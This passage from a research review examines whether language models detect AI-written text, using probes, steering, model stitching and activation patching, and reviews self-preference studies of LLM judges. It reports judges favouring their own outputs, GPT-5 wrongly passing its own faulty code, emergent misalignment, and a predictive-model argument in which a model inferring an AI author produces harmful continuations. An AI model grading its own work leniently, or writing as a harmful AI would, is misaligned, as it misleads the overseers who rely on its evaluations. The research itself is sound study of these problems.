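| OLMo 3 7B | 1.17 (0.24) | 1.21 (0.19) |

All the base models reacted too weakly, while five of the six post-trained models reacted too strongly. Part of this difference arises because post-trained models have more extreme log-odds in general. The increase was 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations in the base models and 2.0 to 5.3 in the post-trained ones, where the standard deviation is that of a model's log-odds across texts by the same kind of author.

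The wording of the sentence also mattered. The figures in the table come from a sentence that gave the share of AI texts first. When the human share came first, the increase in post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61 nats, although the information was the same. Laubrock speculates that a post-trained model uses the sentence less as prior information and more as a hint about the expected answer.

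Every model's log-odds moved in the right direction, which is further evidence that the models did not confuse the two answer words. This evidence is weak because a sentence that emphasises AI could make the word "AI" more probable without any understanding of the question.

### Pushing the activations towards "AI"

A model might use the authorship direction that a probe finds, but with the wrong sign. Laubrock tested this by steering at the last position of the prompt with a vector pointing from the average human text to the average machine text. The main test moved each text two standard deviations along this direction, both towards "AI" and towards "human". For comparison, Laubrock steered along 100 control directions, half random and half computed from arbitrary groupings of the texts.

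Laubrock tested the authorship direction in 17 combinations of model, text collection and layer. In six, it affected the answer more than almost all of the controls did, and in all six, pushing a text towards "AI" made the model favour "human". The table gives the change in the log-odds for "AI", in nats. The last two columns compare the estimated effect of moving a text from the human average to the machine average with the existing difference between the model's answers for human and machine texts.

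| Texts | Model (layer) | Push of two standard deviations | Push from human to machine average | Existing difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Gemma 3 12B (31) | −7.38 | −2.96 | −4.70 |
| Chats | Gemma 3 4B (17) | −1.74 | −0.65 | −3.33 |
| Chats | Qwen3 8B (24) | −1.18 | −0.72 | −1.23 |
| Chats | Qwen3 8B (30) | −2.06 | −0.96 | −1.23 |
| News | Qwen3 8B (24) | −0.43 | −0.50 | −0.59 |
| News | Qwen3 8B (30) | −0.85 | −0.66 | −0.59 |

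This looks like direct evidence of a reversed reading, but the test is partly circular, as Laubrock points out. Suppose the log-odds depend roughly linearly on the activations h at the last position, so that they equal u · h plus a constant. Pushing a text from the human average to the machine average then changes its log-odds by

u · (μ_AI − μ_human) = u · μ_AI − u · μ_human.

The right-hand side is the difference between the average log-odds of the two classes, which Laubrock had already measured without steering. If the model ranks the texts in the wrong order, this difference is usually negative, and steering must reproduce it. Across all 25 combinations, including those for hotel reviews and the truth of statements, the effect of such steering correlated at 0.91 with the existing difference.

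The experiment therefore shows that the reversed ranking lies along the difference between the class averages at the answer position. It does not show that the model represents an author correctly and then reverses the answer, because the same result would occur if the model had used formality as a sign of AI at an earlier stage.

The statistical evidence is also limited. With 100 controls, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, so none of the six results would remain significant after correction for 17 tests. In the other eleven combinations, the authorship direction had no more effect than the controls. In some of these, even the direction along which the model's own answers vary did not clearly have more effect than the controls, so little can be concluded from the lack of an effect.

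Steering at the text's token positions would be a more independent test, because the model would still have to carry the change to its answer. Ackerman and Panickssery did this for self-recognition and changed the model's claims of authorship, but Laubrock did not try it for human-or-AI verdicts.

### Information that a model cannot put into words

A probe can use any direction in activation space, but a model may be able to report only some of what its activations contain. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the part a model can report, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how small changes in a layer's activations affect the final vectors at the same position and later ones, then averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. If w is a word's weight vector in the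 output layer, then moving the activations along Jᵀw makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word now or later.

The researchers call the reportable part of the activations the J-space. It consists of combinations of these word directions, usually no more than 25 at a time. To test whether the J-space affects what the model reports, they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the activation pattern for each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance.

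They then swapped the pattern for the model's chosen item with the pattern for another item. When they swapped only the part inside the J-space, the new item was among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped only the part outside it, this happened in just 5% of trials, although the changes were equally large. The rate fell to zero when they also stopped the new concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. A probe could therefore find a concept in the part of the activations outside the J-space, which is much larger but has almost no influence on what the model reports.

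Other experiments show that a model can use a property without being ready to name it. When the model had to predict the next word of a passage about past events, it chose the right tense, but "past" was not among the words most active in the J-space. The word appeared there when the researchers asked about the time of the events. In another test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model worked with a Spanish passage. The model then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

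None of these experiments tested authorship. As with tense in the first experiment, the activations could contain signs of machine writing while no word for them is active in the J-space. This would explain why a probe succeeds where the model's answer is at chance. However, asking about time was enough to bring "past" into the J-space, and Laubrock's prompt also asks directly who wrote the text. The explanation therefore works only if asking about authorship does not bring a corresponding word into the J-space.

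The account by itself also doesn't explain rankings below chance, because information that never reaches the answer can't reverse the ranking. It and the cue account could still both be true. If a model cannot report the signs of machine writing that a probe uses, its answer may depend on properties it can name, such as formality, and on what it has learned to associate with them.

Researchers can test this, since the method also works on open models. They could put the question before the text and check whether "human" or "AI" becomes active in the J-space as the model reads, and whether the active word matches the true author. They could then split the authorship direction into its parts inside and outside the J-space and steer with each. If only the part inside changed the answer, but most of the probe's accuracy came from the part outside, then the answers would differ from the probe's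 findings at least partly because the model has trouble putting the information into words.

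## Does post-training create the gap, and where in the network does it arise?

Post-training does not create the gap between probes and answers, because the answers of most base models already rank human and machine texts at about chance or worse. In Laubrock's six models, post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers a little further on average, mostly during its first stage. This change depends on weights in the early layers, and from the middle of the network onward it appears at the prompt positions after the text. Post-training can also improve answers. It corrected judgments about negated statements, and training on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts was enough to make one model's verdicts on news accurate.

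### Base and post-trained models on the same prompt

Laubrock compares the base and post-trained versions on the plain prompt, which both can use. The table gives the average d' of the six models' answers, with the median d' of the probes for reference.

| Texts | Base, plain prompt | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format | Probes (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | −0.27 | −0.47 | −0.51 | 1.35 |
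| Newspaper segments | 0.11 | −0.29 | −0.40 | 2.66 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.42 | 0.01 | −0.13 | 3.70 |
| All | 0.09 | −0.25 | −0.35 | – |

The d' of the base models' answers is already 1.6, 2.6 and 3.3 below that of the probes on the three collections, and post-training widens the gap by another 0.2 to 0.4. The base model's d' is below zero in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and collection, including all six models on the chats.

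Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 combinations. Because each model appears three times, the 18 results are not independent, so Laubrock averages the changes within each model family and tests the six averages. All six are negative, with a mean of −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11), though two are tiny (−0.10 for OLMo 2 and −0.06 for OLMo 3). Of the three collections, only the newspaper segments show a reliable decrease when tested alone.

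The wording of the prompt affects the result almost as much as post-training does. Laubrock repeated the comparison with a paraphrased question and with the question placed before the text. Across all three prompts, the mean change was −0.29 (−0.54 to −0.03), and 39 of 54 comparisons were negative. But only 8 of the 18 combinations showed a decrease with every prompt. Six decreases remained significant after correction for 18 tests, and three of those became small increases with one of the other prompts. The average decline is therefore a poor basis for predicting what post-training does to a particular model.

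Labelled examples in the prompt don't remove the difference either. With sixteen examples, the post-trained version still ranked the texts less accurately than the base version in all five comparisons.

The gap can narrow even when the answers become less sensitive, because some probes also got worse. In the last third of Gemma 3 4B's layers, probes at the answer position lost 0.90 on the textbook summaries after post-training, while the answers lost 0.50, so the gap narrowed. The model lost some of the information at the position where it forms its answer. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 and OLMo 3 also had weaker probes at this position on at least one collection.

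### Which stage of post-training matters

Developers usually post-train a model in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example conversations. In preference optimisation, it learns to favour the better of two replies. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good answers, such as correct solutions to maths problems. The developers of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus published a checkpoint (a saved copy) of each model after every stage, so Laubrock could see at which stage the models' answers changed.

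| Texts | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | OLMo 2 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| Textbook | Apertus | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| News | OLMo 2 | −0.14 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| News | OLMo 3 (reasoning version) | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Chats | Apertus | −0.23 | −0.73 | −0.70 |
| Chats | OLMo 2 | −0.07 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

In all six cases, including the one improvement, nearly all of the change came with supervised fine-tuning. The conversational version of OLMo 3, however, got worse on the chats only at the preference stage, and Apertus hardly changed on the newspaper segments at any stage.

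Other kinds of self-knowledge appear at other stages of training, so the early change in human-or-AI verdicts does not generalise to everything models report. *From Simulation to Enaction* followed the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 across training stages, using the model's lower uncertainty on its own text as a sign of recognition. The base model showed essentially no such effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the effect appeared only when the text was in the assistant's turn, and preference optimisation extended it to other positions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether a closely related model can detect when researchers insert a concept into its activations. The base model often reported an insertion when there was none, and false reports fell to about zero only after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation also produced the ability when applied to the base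 model without supervised fine-tuning.

### Model stitching

Knowing the stage doesn't tell us which part of the network changed. To find out, Laubrock built hybrids from two checkpoints of the same model, a technique called model stitching. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer, for example layer 8 of 32.
2. Run the prompt through the first eight layers of one checkpoint.
3. Pass the resulting vectors, unchanged, to layer 9 of the other checkpoint.
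4. Let that checkpoint finish the computation, and read the answer log-odds as usual.

This is possible because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the upper layers of one checkpoint can still process vectors from the other. The hybrids predicted text about as well as ordinary models.

On the textbook summaries, how well a hybrid ranked the texts depended on its lower layers rather than its upper ones. This suggests that fine-tuning changed more than the last steps before the answer.

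| Lower layers | Upper layers | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base (first 8 in Apertus, 16 in OLMo 2) | Fine-tuned | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned (first 8 in Apertus, 6 in OLMo 2) | Base | −0.50 | −0.48 |

An Apertus model with its bottom eight layers from the base model and the other 24 from the fine-tuned model ranks the texts at least as well as the complete base model. The change builds up over layers 3 to 8 in Apertus and layers 1 to 14 in OLMo 2.

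Some hybrids scored outside the range of their two parents. In Apertus, placing eight fine-tuned layers under the base model's layers gave a d' of −0.50, much worse than the fine-tuned model's −0.04. A single fine-tuned layer at the bottom gave 0.73, better than either parent. On the textbook summaries, 10 of the 36 hybrids were reliably outside their parents' range. Laubrock repeated the stitching with statements of fact, which the models judged about as well after fine-tuning as before, and nearly all hybrids stayed within the range. But the models judge those facts well, whereas their authorship rankings are close to chance, so a small disturbance can reorder the texts. A fair control would need a judgment that is also near chance and that fine-tuning barely changed, and Laubrock did not run one.

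The chats only partly support the result. Substituting early base layers undid most or all of the effect of fine-tuning, but the early fine-tuned layers alone did not produce the effect, which required sixteen fine-tuned layers. The early weights clearly matter, but stitching can't show that the difference is computed there.

### Activation patching

Stitching replaces everything below a certain layer, while activation patching replaces only the vectors at chosen positions in the prompt. Laubrock ran one checkpoint, the donor, on a prompt and stored its vectors after a given layer. Laubrock then ran the other checkpoint, the recipient, on the same prompt, overwrote its vectors at some positions at that layer with the donor's, and let it continue to the answer.

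The share of the difference that a patch transfers is

(d' patched − d' recipient) / (d' donor − d' recipient).

A share of 0% means the patch had no effect, and 100% means the recipient ranks the texts as well or as badly as the donor does. The table shows patches at layer 16 on the textbook summaries. For OLMo 2, the column for text positions gives the range over the twelve layers where Laubrock tried the patch.

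| Recipient | Donor | No patch | Text positions | Positions after the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, fine-tuned | Base | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |
| Apertus, base | Fine-tuned | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| OLMo 2, fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 | −0.61 to −0.44 | 0.04 |
| OLMo 2, base | Fine-tuned | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 |

In the first row, replacing the vectors after the text transfers (0.41 + 0.04) / (0.43 + 0.04), or 96%, of the difference. Replacing the vectors of the text has almost no effect. The chats showed the same pattern, including for OLMo 2, whose answers had improved there. So the change occurs at the same positions whether it improves the answers or makes them worse.

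The two models differ in the lower layers. In Apertus, the text positions carried between a fifth and two thirds of the difference at most layers up to layer 12, and none of it from layer 14 onward. In OLMo 2, they carried none of it at any layer. The opening instruction, which names a human and an AI as possible authors, also carried part of the difference in both models.

Early-layer weights and late prompt positions are compatible locations for the gap, because every layer runs at every position. The early layers process the question as well as the text, and they determine what the question's positions take from the text. By layer 16, those positions already contain the needed information. Patching them there transfers all of it at once, which shows where the difference is at that depth, but not which earlier computation produced it. Stitching at a layer is the same as patching every position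 at that layer, so the two methods don't provide independent evidence.

When the question came before the text, patching the text tokens at layer 16 still changed d' by at most 0.12. The few tokens after the text accounted for the whole difference in one of four cases and slightly less than half in the other three.

The results for probes trained on one checkpoint and tested on the other fit this account. At the text positions, the probes lost at most 0.15 in d' on average at any depth. At the answer position, they lost between 0.7 and 1.9 in the last third of the layers. The small loss at the text positions is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of those probes were at the maximum d', where a loss would not show. On the chats, where d' was low enough for a loss to show, the largest loss was 0.16.

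*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) found something similar for behaviour unrelated to authorship. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three models on twelve tasks, then exchanged the stored vectors that later positions read through attention between the base and fine-tuned models. Putting the fine-tuned model's stored context into the base model could transfer the new behaviour, and the reverse exchange could remove it. According to Laubrock, the effect came mainly through the system prompt and chat-format markers. Laubrock's plain prompts contain no such markers, which suggests that the task's position in the prompt is what matters.

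### A judgment that post-training repaired

Negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", show the opposite effect, and they are public. Probes for their truth were at or near the maximum d' of 4.54 in every model, before and after post-training. The answers were not:

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
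| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time, and Apertus's log-odds also ranked the texts in the wrong order. Fine-tuning corrected both models. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 had neither problem. The Gemma base models are weaker evidence because they gave less than a third of their probability to the two answer words.

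In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, probes trained on simple statements ranked negated statements in the wrong order. After fine-tuning, probes trained the same way ranked them correctly, with d' values of 0.69 for OLMo 2 and 3.05 for Apertus. Fine-tuning therefore changed the activations as well as the last step to the answer.

Stitching showed that this repair occurred in layers 9 to 16, deeper than the change for authorship. Patching showed that it began at different positions in the text in the two models. In Apertus, the vectors after the statement carried 96% of the repair at layer 10, while the statement's own vectors never carried more than 23%. In OLMo 2, moving the fine-tuned model's vectors for the statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair. The base model's upper layers could use these vectors correctly, so the base model's main problem was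 how it encoded the statement.

The default prompt asks about truth before presenting the statement, which might have changed how OLMo 2 encoded the statement. When Laubrock put the statement first, its vectors still carried 75% at layer 12. This result is a clear exception to what the preprint's title suggests, that post-training changes only how a model reads out what it represents.

### What the fine-tuning data contain

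The effects may be opposite because fine-tuning gave the models practice at judging truth but not authorship. Laubrock searched all of OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning conversations and a tenth of Apertus's. OLMo 2's data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, and Apertus's contained an estimated 2,300. Neither search found a request to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The five conversations that matched the search pattern were about other things, such as a script for classifying audio.

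The search used fixed text patterns and would miss a request phrased in an unexpected way. It also can't show which examples taught the models to handle negation, since maths and reasoning exercises could have done so. A lack of examples doesn't predict a decline. The search found no examples of judging hotel reviews, yet post-training raised d' on the reviews from 0.06 to 0.50 in Qwen3 and from 0.52 to 0.86 in Gemma 3 12B, while d' fell from 0.45 to 0.08 in Gemma 3 4B.

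### Training a model with different labels

Laubrock then changed the training data directly. All runs started from the base version of OLMo 2 and used the same 20,000 conversations from its original fine-tuning data. They differed only in what came on top:

- Background: nothing.
- Correct labels: 1,994 news texts, each with the question of whether a human or an AI wrote it and the right answer.
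- Stereotyped labels: the same question, with "AI" as the answer for the more formal half of the human texts and the more formal half of the machine texts. Half of these labels were therefore wrong.
- Random labels: the same question with answers assigned by chance.
- Unrelated task: the same texts with a yes-or-no question about their topic.

The texts came from the Austrian news collection described earlier, with machine articles by Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Laubrock trained low-rank adapters, which are small added matrices, and left the original weights unchanged. The table gives the d' of the answers, averaged over three runs, with the developers' own fine-tuned checkpoint in the last column.

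| Test texts | Background | Correct | Stereotyped | Random | Unrelated task | Official checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news collection | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 | −0.14 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 | −0.54 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

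Correct labels closed much of the gap on news. On the newspaper segments, d' reached 2.18 (an AUC of 0.94), although a different model, GPT-5.4, had written the machine texts. Performance on the textbook summaries also improved a lot, to an AUC of 0.84. The unrelated task had almost no effect on the three test collections, so practice at judging texts can't explain the gains.

Fine-tuning on the same correct labels lowered the AUC on the chats to 0.34, which was worse than with random labels or the unrelated task. Both differences are statistically reliable. A probe on the fine-tuned model still separated the chats with a d' of 1.32, compared with 1.42 in the base model. The training had taught the model to use cues that distinguish machine-written news from human-written news, and on the chats those cues lead to the wrong answer.

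If this explanation is right, the newly trained model should tend to answer "AI" for the messages scored highest by a news probe on the original base model, since that probe also ranks the chats in the wrong order. The rank correlation between the model's answers and the probe's scores was 0.68 after training with correct labels, and between −0.12 and 0.04 after the background, random and unrelated training. For a classifier that counts words in the same news texts, the correlation with the answers was only 0.32. When Laubrock held the word-count score constant, the correlation with the probe was still 0.63, which suggests that the training made the answers depend on features the base model already had. Laubrock knew about the reversal on the chats before running this test, so only the item-by-item agreement was a real prediction. A news probe on another model's activations would help show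 whether these features are specific to OLMo 2.

The study shows that labels can set the direction of a model's answers. It doesn't explain why ordinary post-training makes those answers less sensitive, because the background run, which used about 2% of the original conversations, failed to reproduce the effect of the official fine-tuning. The stereotype that AI writing is formal doesn't account for the results of OLMo 2's official checkpoint either. Stereotyped labels raised d' on the textbook summaries and lowered it on the chats, while the official training did the reverse. The stereotyped labels were also correlated with topic, length and generator, so their effect isn't due to formality alone.

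### The opposite result for self-recognition

Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama-3-8B could tell its own texts from human ones only after post-training, whereas Laubrock found a decline after post-training. If we treat Ackerman and Panickssery's accuracies as AUCs, which is only approximately right because they compare matched texts, the average d' rose by about 0.34 over four collections, as much as it fell on average in Laubrock's results.

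The studies differ most obviously in the question put to the model. "Did you write this?" is about the model's own style, whereas "Did a human or an AI write this?" also covers other models' imitations of students and journalists. Laubrock suggests that post-training may improve the first judgment and distort the second. The texts used are consistent with this suggestion. Ackerman and Panickssery's machine texts were summaries and continuations that the model had written as an assistant, so a model that had learned to associate assistant style with "me" would answer correctly. A model that associates formal style with "AI" gets Laubrock's chats wrong.

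Language could also contribute, since Ackerman and Panickssery worked in English and Laubrock's authorship prompts were in German. Laubrock did not test Llama-3-8B, and results varied so much across the six models in that study that a seventh could easily have improved.

The prompt format is a less likely cause. In Llama, the link between the self-recognition vector and the answer appeared only when the prompt contained chat markers, which Laubrock's plain prompt lacks. But the post-trained models scored slightly worse with the chat format than with the plain one, so the missing markers can't account for their low scores.

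The two studies agree more closely about what happens inside the models. In both, the base model's activations already differed between the two kinds of text, and post-training changed how the model's answer depended on those activations. This change gave Llama a modest ability to tell the texts apart, but it made most of the other models' already poor rankings worse.

Asking the same models whether "you" wrote a text and whether "an AI" wrote it would show whether the difference in question causes the conflict. Both the base and post-trained versions should judge the same set of texts, all in one language, including the model's own writing, other models' writing and human writing. If post-training improved the answers about "you" and worsened those about "an AI", the question could explain the conflict without differences in language, model or material.

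## Can authorship information shape a model's behaviour when its answers do not report it?

Information about whether a human or an AI wrote a text can in principle shape a model's behaviour when its answers don't report it, but there is no direct evidence that this happens. A failed verdict shows only that the information doesn't affect that answer. The same activations also affect the scores a model gives, the texts it chooses and the words it writes next, and any of these could depend on authorship even when the verdict doesn't. Language models choose machine text over human text far more often than people do, even when the prompt doesn't ask who wrote it, but style alone could explain that.

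### When models grade their own texts

Developers often use language models to grade text, including text by the same model. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own texts above others that people consider equally good. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models do this because they recognise their own writing. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles, then asked each model which summary in a pair was better and which it had written. All three favoured their own summaries, most strongly when the other summary was by a person.

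When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with more than trivial accuracy, and even GPT-4 was very reluctant to claim any text. Yet GPT-3.5 also showed signs of rating its own summaries higher. A model's ratings can therefore vary with authorship even when its verdicts about authorship hardly do. But the researchers had no independent measure of quality, so the higher ratings may have been deserved.

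Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to pick their own summary from a pair. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose with it. Models trained on control tasks, such as picking the longer summary, fell on the same line relating recognition to preference. The researchers call this initial evidence of a causal link, not proof. Another explanation is that training on the recognition question carried over to the preference question, since both ask for a choice between the same two summaries. A model trained to pick the longer summary might do so in answer to both questions, which would also put it on the line.

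### Quality, familiarity and shared mistakes

A judge that can't solve a problem may vote for its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right. To allow for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's. They measured the probability that the judge voted for its own answer, replaced that answer with an equally poor one by another model, and measured again. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

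P(vote for own poor answer) − P(vote for another model's poor answer).

On a set of open-ended requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39.1%, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. On a reading test, it gave its own inferior answers an average of 33.5%, which was 7.6 points less than it gave other models'. Across four earlier studies that the researchers reproduced, about half of the effects remained statistically significant.

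A model may also favour its own text because it is familiar. *From Simulation to Enaction* reports that Wataoka and colleagues found in 2024 that judges favour text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so the model would tend to favour it even without recognising it. Perplexity doesn't seem to explain everything, though. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compares answers in different languages, found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity.

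In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested several explanations for self-preference using requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a software test. They divided how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On code, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures and 1.9% of the others', a ratio of 20. The ratio is high partly because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. When the researchers used only tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed, the ratio was still between 5 and 12.

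They also separately analysed the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each of nine open models. For these outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on code and 1.03 on medical advice, both reliably above 1, but 0.94 on following instructions, which is consistent with no self-preference. Familiarity therefore does not seem to explain the whole effect on code.

The same nine models also gave a verdict on whether they had written each output, so their preferences and verdicts can be compared directly. The table gives the ratio for outputs that the judge had actually written.

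| Task | Judge claimed the output | Judge did not claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Medical advice | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Code | 1.88 | 0.72 |

If authorship influenced ratings without affecting the verdict, the last column should be above 1. It is reliably below 1 for medical advice and code, and not reliably above 1 for instructions. This is evidence against a hidden self-preference in these models. It is not strong evidence that recognition causes the preference, since a judge may claim an output as its own because it looks correct. Splitting other models' outputs in the same way would help distinguish these explanations.

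GPT-5 might also pass its own faulty code because it makes the same mistake when checking as when writing. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) gives some support for this kind of explanation. Replacing words with synonyms reduced self-preference, which suggests that style matters. But when the judge paraphrased the rival's answer, which should have removed the difference in style, both recognition and self-preference increased. The researchers suggest that a judge also favours answers it agrees with, which it can do without any information about who wrote them.

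Stating a text's author in the prompt can change how a model rates it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), changing the stated author changed the scores of identical texts. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, though only on one of two news collections. In a pilot for *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), however, the label made little difference. Two models accepted 44.3% of correct fixes to a draft described as their own and 43.5% of fixes to one described as another model's. None of these experiments shows that a model infers the author from the text.

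### A shared preference for machine text

Much of what looks like self-preference may be a preference for machine text in general. Laurito and colleagues had five models from 2024 or earlier choose between human and machine descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models had written the machine descriptions. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the results to test whether each model favoured its own descriptions more than expected, given how attractive all five models found them and how often that model chose machine text. The table shows how often the models chose the machine text over the human text.

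| Texts | Judge's own text | Other models' texts | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | 1.3 (−2.6 to 5.3) |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 (−4.6 to 2.7) |
| Film summaries | 67.4% | 62.0% | 5.4 (−1.3 to 12.1) |

Over all three collections the difference is 1.9 points (−0.8 to 4.6). The preference for machine text is far larger. The five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time, so the descriptions were not better by human standards. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the answer, as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the counts are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

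These models' choices therefore depend strongly on something that differs between human and machine text, although nobody asked them about authorship. That difference could well be style. Żatuchin reports that *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reduced self-preference by a third to a half by rewriting both answers in one style.

No known study has measured preference, verdict and an authorship probe on the same model and texts. Separate studies have made each measurement on closely related Llama models' summaries of BBC news. The probe comes from *LLM Self-Recognition* and the verdicts from Ackerman and Panickssery. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured preference, but against GPT-3.5's summaries instead of human ones.

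They also steered the judge with a vector computed from its biased and unbiased votes. This reversed 97% of the judge's unjustified votes for its own summaries when authorship was hidden, but also 87% of the justified ones. The vector seems mostly to push the vote towards the other summary. This result shows that steering can change a preference, but it does not show that the preference depends on authorship.

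### Writing and reporting by different routes

*From Simulation to Enaction* provides the clearest evidence that a model's writing and its reports about its own text can depend on different information. It reports directions in Llama-3.1-70B's activations that track surprise, meaning how improbable the latest token was under the model's own predictions. Steering towards high surprise made the model's next-token predictions less certain, and steering towards low surprise made them more certain.

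They then had the model answer a question and report whether someone else had supplied the opening words of its answer. When it reads a request such as "Think of a food", the model settles on a topic before it starts writing, and its report depends on whether the opening matches that topic. The researchers could make the model report a planted opening when there was none, or fail to report a real one, by replacing the stored vectors for the user's request. When they split the effect of this replacement into two parts, the part along the directions for surprise and uncertainty left the report unchanged, and the rest reproduced the full effect.

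The surprise caused by a planted opening could thus affect what a model writes even when the model does not report the opening. But surprise measures how well the text fits this model's predictions, not whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Training a model to recognise its own text can also affect seemingly unrelated behaviour. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that make a model misbehave well beyond the subject of the training. To prevent this, they also trained it to recognise its own text, which reduced misbehaviour on all four measures. Since this training changes the model's weights, the result doesn't show what a model does with authorship cues in a particular prompt.

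### Predicting what an AI would write

The safety argument comes from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), which treats a pretrained language model as a predictor of text collected from the internet. To predict a document well, the model has to infer something about how it was produced, such as who wrote it and why. If the model infers from the prompt that the author is an AI, the best prediction is whatever that AI would write next, and the user may not know that the model has made this inference.

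For a prompt x and a possible continuation y, this amounts to

P(y | x) = P(AI | x) · P(y | x, AI) + P(human | x) · P(y | x, human).

Suppose an AI author would continue a text with harmful advice 10% of the time and a human author 0.1% of the time. If the model infers from the prompt that the author is 5% likely to be an AI, it gives the advice about 0.6% of the time. At 90%, it does so about 9% of the time. The risk therefore depends on both the inference and what the model expects an AI author to write. If the model expects an AI author to write like a careful assistant, the inference would do little harm.

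Writing "a human wrote this" in the prompt doesn't remove the risk. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a prompt gives a model observations, not facts about the world. The words "New York Times" can appear in a document that the newspaper never published, and an AI can claim to be human.

The argument applies only if a model works like such a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues consider this plausible for pretrained models, but they list alternatives, including that a model is a loose collection of rules of thumb. They are less certain about models trained further on human feedback. An assistant already writes as an AI, so the concern is that it might start writing as a different AI.

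### Why neither a denial nor a probe is enough

A model could attribute a prompt to a person and still continue it as an AI would, because its verdict compares only two words while a continuation draws on the whole vocabulary. If the model is a predictor, its verdict is also a continuation. Suppose it infers that an AI imitating a student wrote the prompt, as was true of many of Laubrock's chat messages. Such an author might well answer "human" when asked whether a human or an AI wrote the message, so the model would answer "human" because it had inferred an AI author.

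A successful probe can't establish the inference either. A model may continue formal prose formally only because formal words tend to follow one another. A probe that detects style would then succeed, and the continuation would resemble machine text, even if the model had no representation of an author. Gurnee and colleagues' model continued a passage in Spanish while reporting that it was French, so a continuation can follow the text independently of what the model reports about it.

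### An experiment on continuations

A better test would change the authorship signal in the activations, keep the text fixed and measure what the model writes next:

1. Find a direction that ranks human and machine texts correctly even where cues such as formality reverse.
2. Give the model the beginning of a text without asking about its author, and add or subtract the direction at the positions of that text only.
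3. Measure the probabilities of two prepared continuations that are equally long and formal. One might mention the writer's schooldays, and the other the writer's training data.
4. Ask for a verdict in a separate run with the same change to the activations.

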